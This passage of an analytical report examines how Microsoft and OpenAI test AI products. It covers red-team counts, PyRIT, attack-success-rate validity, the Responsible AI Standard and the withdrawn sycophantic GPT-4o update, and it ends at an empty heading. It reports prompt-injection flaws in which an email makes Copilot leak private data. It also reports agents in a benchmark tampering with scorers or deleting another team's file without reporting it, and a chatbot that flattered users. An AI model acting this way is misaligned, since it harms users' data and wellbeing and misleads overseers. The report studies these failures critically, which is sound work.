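The figure for 2021 to October 2024 is also consistent with these figures, but it overlaps with the 2024 count, so adding the two would count some operations twice. If the team spread its 67 operations evenly over 2024, it would have finished 50 to 56 of them by October. That would leave roughly 25 to 30 for the previous three years combined. Adding the last months of 2024 and all of 2025 brings the total since 2021 to at least about 190.

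On another page, Microsoft counts the same "more than 100" generative AI products from 2018 instead of 2021. The writer probably just used the year the team was founded. The difference can't be large, since Microsoft had few generative products before 2021.

A bigger problem is that an operation is a vague unit, since it may cover one plugin or several models. The totals imply that some operations covered more than one product. The counts also omit how many flaws the team found, how serious they were and how many the product teams fixed. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, so the central team can have tested only a small share of them. The growth from 67 to 100 is good evidence that Microsoft is doing more red teaming, but not that fewer failures reach users.

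### What automation adds, and what people still judge

The team could not have kept up with this growth by hand. In February 2024 it released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, as free software. PyRIT contains sets of starting prompts, converters that rewrite them, strategies for attacking over several turns, and scorers that classify the replies. A tester supplies the goal and chooses which parts to use.

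PyRIT can try far more prompt variants than a person could type, and it can repeat each one. A language model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, but with enough repetitions the team can estimate how likely a particular failure is, at least for the prompts it tried. In April 2025 Microsoft announced that it had built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for developing AI products, so customers can run similar tests on their own systems.

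In its summary of the white paper, Microsoft argues that red teaming cannot be fully automated. A language model can recognize hate speech or explicit sexual content in a reply, but it is less reliable at judging replies about medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical and biological weapons. Wrong medical advice can be fluent and polite, and a model that shares the chatbot's misconception will pass it. The team therefore needs specialists to assess replies on these subjects.

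Culture is another difficulty, because developers train and test language models mostly in English. Translated English test questions will miss insults and political sensitivities that have no English equivalent, so people who know the place have to decide what counts as harm there. The team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models had received safety training only in English, but safe behaviour such as refusing harmful requests carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. However, all four languages have a great deal of written text, and the white paper calls for more work on languages with less.

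Testers also have to imagine how a reply would feel to someone in trouble, as in the distress case. A scorer can check whether the chatbot mentioned a helpline, but it is much harder to write a rule for whether the reply was cold or encouraged someone to rely on the chatbot instead of a friend. Judging such replies all day is also hard on the testers, and the white paper recommends that red teams give their members ways to disengage and mental health support.

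### Published cases and "security theater"

This evidence shows that the team finds real flaws of very different kinds, but not what share of the flaws it finds. Microsoft chose the five case studies to illustrate lessons, so a reader can't tell whether they are typical, and a team that missed most serious flaws could have published the same five.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found this difficulty across the industry in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined six exercises for which they could find public accounts: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, others at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the public event at DEF CON. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only three accounts included specific examples of harmful output, and the Bing Chat account was not one of them. Companies also often left out details of their fixes,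 so outsiders struggled to tell whether the fixes were sufficient.

Security theater means measures that make people feel safe without doing much for their safety. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater" when nobody has agreed on what it involves, what it should cover or what a company must disclose afterwards. They don't apply the term to red teaming as such. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors, and they report that in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

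Their explanation for the lack of blocked releases is more troubling for the 2021 proposal. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to launch. An external team may be more willing to recommend it but usually cannot enforce it. They suggest mixed teams, along with some way to hold the company accountable for how it responds to the team's recommendations.

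Six cases are not many, and a record of no blocked releases is ambiguous. The companies may have fixed the worst faults in time, or dropped other products early without announcing them. A company could resolve much of this ambiguity by publishing how often a red-team finding delayed a launch. That number would also make Microsoft's operation counts much more informative.

### When attack success rates mislead

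A company might instead publish an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that differences in these rates often don't support the conclusions drawn from them, such as the one most readers would draw if the rate fell from 20 percent to 5 percent between two versions of a chatbot, that the new version was safer. All six work at Microsoft, most in its research division.

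They treat the observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, α, that an attack succeeds. To define α, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have (and how common each one is), and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do. Two observed rates support a meaningful comparison if they meet a pair of conditions:

- **Conceptual coherence.** It must make sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical study that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. More patients would make each number more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.
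- **Measurement validity.** Each observed rate must be a valid measurement of its own underlying probability.

Red teams can easily break the first condition by counting attempts differently. Suppose a harmful prompt succeeds against a chatbot 5 percent of the time. A tester who tries it once has a 5 percent chance of recording a success. A tester who tries it 20 times on the same chatbot and keeps the best result has a chance of about 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the attempts are independent.

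Errors by the model that judges replies can make a comparison between chatbots misleading. In an invented example, two chatbots each give a harmful reply to 10 percent of attacks, and the judge model recognizes 90 percent of harmful replies from each. It wrongly flags 5 percent of the first chatbot's harmless replies but 20 percent of the second's, perhaps because the second repeats the request before refusing it. The reported rates are then 13.5 percent and 27 percent, which makes the second chatbot look twice as dangerous.

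Where a company has a written policy, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting an attack as truly successful when an expert rules that the reply violates the policy. The judge model only approximates that ruling, so a company that wants to hold many products to one threshold would have to check its judge against experts on each kind of product and use the same number of attempts for all of them.

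*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that this diagnosis is only qualitative, because it doesn't measure how far the evidence falls short or separate the gaps that more data would close from those that would remain. The criticism is fair, but the practical warning still holds, and Microsoft repeats it. Its 2026 report acknowledges "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one AI system to judge another, and adds that common approaches can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

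### Flaws that outsiders found

In January 2025, the same month Microsoft published the white paper, the security firm Aim Security reported a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails, chats and files. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an attacker could have stolen an organization's sensitive data by sending an email, without the victim doing anything. GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, published its entry for the flaw on 11 June 2025 and records no exploitation.

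According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft took nearly five months to fix the flaw, a time Aim Security's co-founder considered very long for a flaw of this kind. Microsoft had a fix ready by April but held it back after its engineers discovered further vulnerabilities in May. An earlier attempt to block the attack's routes through the affected apps had failed.

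Microsoft's red team knew about this type of attack. The white paper explains the team's recording scheme with the example of a scammer whose email manipulates an assistant that summarizes messages. EchoLeak shows that a serious instance of a failure can remain in one of a company's main products even when its red team understands that type of failure well enough to use it as an example.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that outside researchers later found three more ways for an email to make Copilot leak private work data. The recipient didn't have to open the email, but did have to ask Copilot for something during normal work. Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

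There are too few of these cases to calculate a miss rate. It also isn't public whether the red team had tested the affected versions, or had reported a related weakness that the product team hadn't yet fixed. More broadly, Microsoft states that its Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The centre classified about 40 percent of those cases as not a vulnerability, not a safety harm or impossible to reproduce, which leaves roughly 360 that may have been real problems. Some of these probably concerned products that the red team never tested, so the number doesn't measure the team's performance, but it gives a rough idea of how many problems are found in other ways.

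Incident reports miss other problems. Microsoft found that every AI incident in 2024 involved people trying to misuse a product or get around its protections, and that none came from a malfunction or from harmless use. Ordinary users may have been well protected, but a stolen file is also much more likely to be recorded as an incident than a cold reply to a grieving person or a string of poor answers to people who write in dialect. Those users may stop using the product without reporting the problem.

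A company can estimate how many flaws its red team misses by using a method biologists use to count animals they can't see. Two teams test the same version of a product without sharing results. If one finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m. For example, if the internal team finds 40 flaws and an outside team finds 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 100, so the internal team has missed about 60. The true number is probably higher, because flaws that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other too. Even so, the estimate would be more useful than another year's count of operations, and a company that already pays for internal and outside testing could produce it fairly cheaply.

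### Repeated testing, outside firms and universities

Microsoft writes that every system is vulnerable because people make mistakes and attackers are persistent. The company's aim is to make an attack take more resources than it is worth. Microsoft recommends "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack a system, measure the problem, help the developers reduce it and then attack again. The company used this method on its Phi-3 models. Repeated testing also helps catch new weaknesses created by repairs.

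The argument works well for thieves, who may give up if stealing a file takes too much effort, but not for the distressed user, who will encounter the failure by accident. Safety failures of that kind still have to be judged by how often they happen, and more rounds of testing help only if the testers try the kinds of conversations real users have.

Microsoft has also responded by bringing in more people. In the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) also announced work with the US government on shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. Common procedures could make results easier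 to compare, and Chouldechova and colleagues see the difficulty of comparing results as the greatest weakness.

On 27 July 2026 the red team, which had eight years' experience, launched the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). In the announcement, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) conceded that many of the most serious failures require specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own".

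One half of the alliance is research funding. Microsoft gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. NYU (2026) and the University of Washington (2026) each report receiving $25,000. If every gift was the same size, the total was $450,000. The lack of conditions protects the researchers' independence, but it also means they don't have to test Microsoft products, and $25,000 won't pay for much testing.

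The other half is a network of specialists that Microsoft is still building. They can join the red team's operations when the team lacks the right language or technical knowledge, which should help with the cultural and medical judgments that PyRIT can't make. The specialists will work on operations that Microsoft runs, unlike the researchers behind EchoLeak and ReLeak, who investigated Copilot independently.

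## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard across many products

Microsoft's red team can test only a small share of the company's releases, so most products depend on other checks. The main one is the Responsible AI Standard, a set of requirements for Microsoft teams that build AI systems. The company introduced the first version internally in the fall of 2019 and published the second in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022), a year after the proposal by Tan and colleagues.

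One of the failures that shaped Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard was in speech recognition. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products from across the industry had error rates nearly twice as high for some Black and African American communities as for white users. When Microsoft (2022) announced the Standard, it conceded that its tests before release had not covered enough of the variety in how people speak. The company hired a sociolinguist, set out to collect more varied speech data and later based part of the Standard on that experience.

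### Goals and requirements in the 2022 version

The 2022 Standard has 17 goals under six headings: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Each goal describes in a sentence what Microsoft's systems should be like and which systems it covers. Most goals have numbered requirements for steps the product team must take, and some also list recommended tools. The goals on privacy, security and accessibility have no requirements of their own and refer teams to other company policies.

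A team begins with an impact assessment that describes what the system is for, whom it affects and what harm it could do. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts, and the team must update it at least once a year and before each new release stage. The team also writes "Responsible Release Criteria", the test results the system should achieve.

The fairness goal on quality of service comes closest to the tests that Tan and colleagues had in mind. For each performance measure, the team documents any minimum score that every demographic group should reach and the largest acceptable difference between groups. The difference can be absolute or relative, and in the earlier example that choice decided whether the essay scorer passed. Microsoft lets the team choose both the type of limit and its value.

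A system that misses a target may still be released. For example, if it falls short on human oversight, the team and its reviewers agree on a plan for managing the shortfall until the team can fix it. If a gap between demographic groups remains after the team reconsiders the design, the team documents any "justifiable factors" behind the gap and informs customers.

Red teaming appears only once in the 2022 text, as a recommended way to look for stereotyping and demeaning output. Tan and colleagues wanted the red team to maintain the tests for the whole standard, but Microsoft gave that work to the product teams.

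### The three reliability and safety goals

The first goal, RS1, requires the team to define reliable and safe behaviour for its system and to document an acceptable error rate. The team then identifies the operational factors, meaning the conditions that affect performance, such as input quality. It sets an acceptable range for each factor and a maximum error rate within that range. Some uses may need stricter limits. Finally, the team tests the system and gives customers the results. The information it must share doesn't include the acceptable error rate, so customers may not know whether the results meet the team's own standard.

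Suppose the phone company followed RS1. Its team might accept errors in 5 percent of messages and list dialect as an operational factor. When the chatbot misreads half of the messages in dialect, the team has to work on the problem. If it still can't meet its criteria, it must reassess the chatbot's intended uses and update the documentation, which could mean listing dialect as unsupported. The team would then have complied with RS1 without helping the customers who write in dialect. It might still catch the problem under the fairness goal, provided it had identified these customers as a group at risk.

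RS2 requires a team to design the system to avoid each predictable failure likely to harm someone, or to build a fallback. For failures nobody predicted, the team documents how long it would take to return to an earlier version, switch off a feature or update a model everywhere. The aim is to keep these times short, but RS2 sets no maximum, so a team that needs ten days could still satisfy the written requirement.

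RS3 covers the period after release. Teams must give customers and the public ways to report problems, and specify how often someone reviews the reports and how quickly the team should resolve them. They must also repeat many of their earlier tests. If a system no longer meets a target, the team works out a plan with its reviewers. If new evidence shows that a system is unfit for one of its uses, the team must either withdraw that use and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

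| Goal | What the team records | Measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| RS1, reliable and safe operation | Error rates, overall and within stated conditions | Required, but the team chooses it |
| RS2, failures and repairs | Time to repair, switch off or roll back | None; the team only states the time |
| RS3, monitoring after release | Frequency of reviews, and whether earlier targets still hold | The team's own targets and schedule |

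None of the three goals contains a company-wide number. IMDA's objection to a universal baseline is a good reason to leave one out, but compliance with RS1 then means only that a product's team chose an error rate, tested against it and dealt with the result in an approved way. One compliant product could have ten times as many errors as another. A company that wanted more uniformity could set numbers for each class of product, such as one maximum error rate for all customer-service chatbots.

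### The 2026 redesign

Microsoft kept adding to the Standard after 2022. It wrote requirements for generative AI in 2023, and over the next two years it issued guidance on newer features such as persistent memory and agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). By 2026 it had redesigned the whole Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the redesign, and Microsoft analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws as part of it.

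The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. The Deployer Chapter, which has no predecessor, covers AI applications from other companies that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to outsiders through its own websites and products. A team that deploys another company's application knows less about how it works, so it starts with the developer's documentation. It then assesses the risks of its intended use and records any remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. Deployments for uses in restricted categories cannot proceed.

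The Developer Chapter distinguishes between models (such as a language model), platform services (such as one on which customers build their own agents) and applications (such as Copilot). These layers suit NLP systems well because the model is only one part of the system.

Core requirements apply to every layer. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for extra precautions. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents or the most advanced models. One set of these requires teams working on chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users to use techniques to prevent the chatbot from behaving as if it were human. Teams must also set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. The Standard's core and scenario requirements for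 models also draw on Microsoft's separate framework for severe risks.

Microsoft can now change the rules for agents without rewriting the other rules. But "complies with the Standard" means something different for each combination of layer and scenario, so an outsider would need to know which requirements applied to a product to interpret the claim.

Outsiders can't currently find this out because Microsoft has described the redesigned Standard but does not appear to have published its text. *Responsible AI in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) explains the structure without reproducing the requirements. Microsoft's web page *Principles and approach* offers "The Microsoft Responsible AI Standard" without naming a version. The latest full public text seems to be the 2022 version, though Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples from it.

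Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new Standard contains the company-wide thresholds that the old one lacked. A superseded version is of limited use for the public scrutiny that Tan and colleagues wanted.

Microsoft gets some outside checking through certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification covers products that include Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. It is evidence that the company has a working management process, but it can't replace test results because ISO 42001 doesn't set a maximum error rate for a chatbot.

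### From risk questions to release

A release review starts with a few factual questions about the product, which any employee should be able to answer. Software uses the answers to assign a risk level and direct the team to the relevant requirements. With thousands of releases a year, some sorting of this kind is unavoidable. However, one wrong answer can send a risky product to a less demanding review, and Microsoft has added quality control to catch such mistakes.

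Some products need an extra review by the Sensitive Uses team, part of the company's Office of Responsible AI. This happens when foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritizes access to healthcare might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine people's human rights.

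Copilot Health went through this review. It is a part of Copilot where people can ask health questions and add medical records and wearable data. The reviewers and the product team worried about answers without a credible source, and about answers that were correct in general but wrong for the person asking. For example, someone who mentions a sore calf may not think to add that they have just taken a long-haul flight, even though that could change the advice considerably.

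The team designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions and to favour sources that meet published criteria for credibility. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, as well as members of the public, evaluated its clarity, tone, safety and other qualities. In May 2026 Microsoft released it to a limited group of adults in the United States.

This account convincingly shows how a review can turn a general worry into a specific change. Microsoft describes the precautions the team took, but it doesn't report how often Copilot Health still failed to ask about something like the flight, or what failure rate it would have considered too high.

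### Severity ratings for flaws

Microsoft applies one severity scale, from Low to Critical, to many products. The Microsoft Security Response Center uses it to sort the flaws that people report. In August 2023 Microsoft extended the scale from ordinary security flaws to AI systems, as its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced.

The rating depends mainly on what an attacker could achieve. In a prompt injection, an attacker slips a model instructions that change what it does. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if the attacker can take another user's data without that user doing anything, and as Important if the user has to click on something first. EchoLeak, the flaw that let an attacker steal data by sending an email, is Critical by this definition. Microsoft doesn't count getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt as a vulnerability.

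Harmful content has no severity ratings. The Security Response Center only decides whether a report is in scope for investigation. The phone company's three failures would probably come out as follows:

| Failure | Microsoft's category | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A crafted message extracts a stranger's call records | Prompt injection | Critical |
| The chatbot insults a customer | Inappropriate language | No rating |
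| The chatbot misreads messages in dialect | Fairness | No rating |

Microsoft can still investigate problems that have no severity rating. Fairness includes "reduced quality of service" for a demographic group, so Microsoft would accept a report about dialect. But an engineer with two weeks and a long list of bugs gets much clearer guidance about the leak than about the dialect problem, even if the dialect problem affects far more customers. It is also easier to write a common scale for stolen data than for a bad answer, whose seriousness depends on who asked and why. Microsoft says it doesn't rate content problems "at this stage", so it may add ratings later.

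### How far reviews and red-team operations reach

Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, and about 30 percent of them concerned agents. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews in that period, nearly a quarter of the more than 1,900 submissions the Sensitive Uses team has processed since 2019.

The red team carried out about 100 operations in 2025, or about one for every 25 generative AI reviews. The comparison is rough because the periods covered by the two counts overlap by only six months, a large product may need separate reviews for several features, and one operation can cover several products. The red team earlier covered about 100 products for every 80 operations. At that rate, 100 operations would cover about 125 products, equal to 5 percent of the number of reviews. Even if each operation covered five products, the figure would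 be only 20 percent.

Sensitive Use reviews alone outnumber red-team operations by more than four to one, so most products can't get a full operation, probably including many that Microsoft considers sensitive. The company relies on product teams' own tests, central automated evaluations and reviewers' judgment for products that don't get one.

The quality of that judgment would be easier to assess if Microsoft published the outcomes of its reviews. Microsoft does not say in its account of release reviews how many products it refused, delayed or changed. The figure of 2,500 is also a little unclear, because Microsoft describes it in one place as releases it assessed and in another as cases that teams submitted for guidance.

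In 2022 Microsoft withdrew features of its Azure Face service meant to infer people's emotions, gender and age, to bring the service into line with the Standard. After a Sensitive Uses review, it also restricted access to Custom Neural Voice, which can imitate a real person's voice. More recently, the team behind the image generator MAI-Image-1 found that it sometimes added children to scenes when nobody had asked for them. The team made the filter stricter, accepting that it would block some harmless pictures. The team that runs a customer-support agent on Microsoft's websites halts deployment if test results fall below its quality bar, but Microsoft doesn't disclose the bar or how often deployment has been halted.

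These cases show that the Standard can lead Microsoft to give up something of value, since a company is unlikely to withdraw a feature that customers already use just to look responsible. They don't show how often this happens. A count of refusals alone wouldn't show it, because a good standard would discourage bad products long before the final review. The number of reviews that led to a required change would be more informative, especially if broken down by type of change.

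### Two models from one company

Comparable results for many products from one company are rare, but some outside tests let readers compare models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds an illegitimate shortcut to a good score. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each model did this, averaged over 25 scenarios.

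Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. Twenty-five scenarios are too few for precise rates, but a gap of almost 55 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance. A customer who had good experiences with one of these models would be wrong to expect the same of the other just because Google made both.

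However, the gap doesn't measure compliance with Google's own rules. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios and decided what counted as cheating, and a run that fails its test may not break any Google rule. The two models are from different generations, so Google may have had different requirements when it released them. The test also covers models acting as agents in Gray Swan's environments, whereas a finished Google product may have filters, limited permissions or a person who approves each deletion. The scores are consistent with both models having passed Google's release reviews, and also with one having failed and been released under an exception.

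Models from the same company don't always differ widely. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs in the same test. A company standard didn't necessarily produce this similarity, since the two models may have had similar training.

Testing compliance would require the company's written requirement, the threshold for each product and the result. Microsoft already asks its teams to record all three. Since January 2026, it has published 20 documents, called cards, about its applications and platform services. These cards would be a natural place to print each team's threshold beside its result.

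## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

Microsoft publishes few results of its release reviews, but OpenAI has explained one of its failed releases in detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account that OpenAI published on 29 April. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison had called the first account "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

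### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI writes that the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how the chatbot saw "potential" in a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, an idea a user had put to it as a joke. Such approval is more dangerous when the idea concerns someone's health or savings, a risk that Fortune (2025) also raised.

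Restoring the earlier version, from late March, didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases don't establish the cause, and it would be a mistake to attribute the crises to an update that was live for about four days.

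### What the update changed

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals rate qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like the response. Their relative weights largely determine how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

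OpenAI didn't publish the weights it used, but an invented example shows how a small change in weights can make training favor flattery. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. The primary signal scores an honest critique at 0.8 and a flattering reply at 0.5, while user ratings score the critique at 0.4 and the flattery at 0.9. If user ratings have 30 percent of the weight, the critique scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.62. At 40 percent, the flattery scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, and training begins to push the model toward it.

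### The checks before release

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on expert testing | Long conversations with experienced staff | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No result published, but nothing stopped the launch |
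| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users, compared with the existing version | Users seemed to like it |

Red teaming isn't in the table because OpenAI reserved it for models that might be among its most capable and for risky new product features. OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle, and neither account mentions a red-team exercise for it. A red team that only imitated attackers might still have missed the fault, since the people at risk were ordinary users asking for advice. Microsoft's testers, by contrast, had played ordinary users in distress.

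The A/B test was also not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then counted such ratings among the evidence that the model was good. If flattery earns approval, it will raise both the reward in training and the ratings in the test.

### A published rule that no release test measured

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document first published in 2024 that describes how its models should behave. The version in force at the time, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dates from 11 April, two weeks before the release. Under the heading "Don't be sycophantic", it states that the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

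Under the rule, the facts in an answer to an objective question shouldn't change with the way a user phrases the question, and on subjective questions the assistant should give constructive feedback. In one worked example, a reply breaks the rule by praising a haiku without mentioning that it lacks the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. Elsewhere the document forbids even white lies, such as assuring someone who cheated on a girlfriend that she will forgive them.

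The part about objective questions is almost a reliability test in Tan and colleagues' sense. A tester could ask the same factual question neutrally, then with a correct opinion attached, then with a mistaken one, and check whether the facts in the answer change. Feedback on poems and business plans is harder to score, but the worked examples would have given testers a starting point.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though one was in development. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't made that work part of the release process. Building a sycophancy test was already possible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

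OpenAI therefore released a model that broke its own clear, published standard. This is strong evidence that a written standard doesn't secure compliance by itself. It doesn't refute the 2021 proposal, in which every requirement has a test and a threshold. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one. Without an agreed threshold, even a test might not have been enough. OpenAI could have dismissed a mediocre score because users liked the model, just as easily as it dismissed its testers' unease.

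Publication did help outsiders identify the failure, because they could point to a rule that OpenAI had broken instead of only complaining about the chatbot's tone. It also made independent testing possible. *SpecEval* (2025) audited models against their makers' published specifications. One model wrote prompts to test each statement in a specification, the model under audit answered them, and a judge model assessed whether the answers complied. The paper focused mainly on results in which a company's model judged its own answers.

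But the Model Spec is a weaker promise than the standard Tan and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI calls it a target in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and usually aims for it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. The spec also covers only the model, not other parts of the product such as memory and monitoring. A user who finds a violation can't easily tell whether it is a bug or something OpenAI hasn't implemented yet.

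### Testers' unease against users' approval

OpenAI says it finally had to decide whether to withhold the update solely because some expert testers had misgivings, when test results were good and trial users liked it. The company released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The decision is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. Every update to a chatbot's personality changes its tone, and people who know the old version well may dislike the new one just because it is different. An engineer also can't tell from "slightly off" what to fix, or when the problem has gone.

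Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the faulty updates and 30 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about 8 faulty ones and 27 harmless ones. If the company blocked all 35, about three in four of the blocked updates would be harmless.

User approval is evidence against most faults, since people dislike slow replies and broken code, but it can be evidence of a fault when the fault is flattery. Suppose users favour 60 percent of the harmless updates but 80 percent of the faulty ones, because the faulty ones flatter them. Of the 35 updates the testers disliked, users would favour about 6.4 faulty ones and 16.2 harmless ones. User approval would then raise the chance of a serious fault from 23 percent to 28 percent, which slightly strengthens the testers' case.

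More ratings wouldn't solve this, because users may not notice what is wrong. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* similarly points out that victims of manipulation may not recognize it.

A 28 percent chance of a serious fault easily justifies a delay, though still not an automatic block. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so an extra week of testing for one of them would have slowed releases only slightly. Staff could have turned their vague impression into a measurement by collecting the conversations that felt wrong, giving the same prompts to the old and new versions, and having people judge which reply was more flattering without knowing which version wrote it.

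Accounts differ on how vague the testers' impression was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the decision-makers knew about the discussion, they knew that testers had named a specific fault, which the Model Spec prohibits.

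The reporters also point to a commercial motive. Four employees said that trial users were more likely to return to this version daily, and return rates had become an important measure for the product team by April. This made a favourable trial result harder to question, though it doesn't prove that anyone knowingly put growth ahead of safety.

### What OpenAI promised

In its second account, OpenAI promised to consider hallucination (invented facts), deception, reliability and personality formally as reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking releases on the strength of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

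- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch;
- improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the models it added to ChatGPT in August 2026, reflects the promise about small updates. It covers an incremental update and reports both scores that improved and scores that got worse.

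The tests against the Model Spec are also public. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the document. A grader model reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply counts as compliant if the median score is at least 6. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of prompts, GPT-5 Instant on 82 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. Part of the difference is because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models.

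This is much closer to the 2021 proposal than anything OpenAI had in April 2025, but it detects flattery poorly. It has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause, and the overall score counts them all equally. A model could become much more sycophantic and still raise its overall score by following formatting instructions better. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously and describe the view as "low-resolution".

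### How OpenAI measures flattery now

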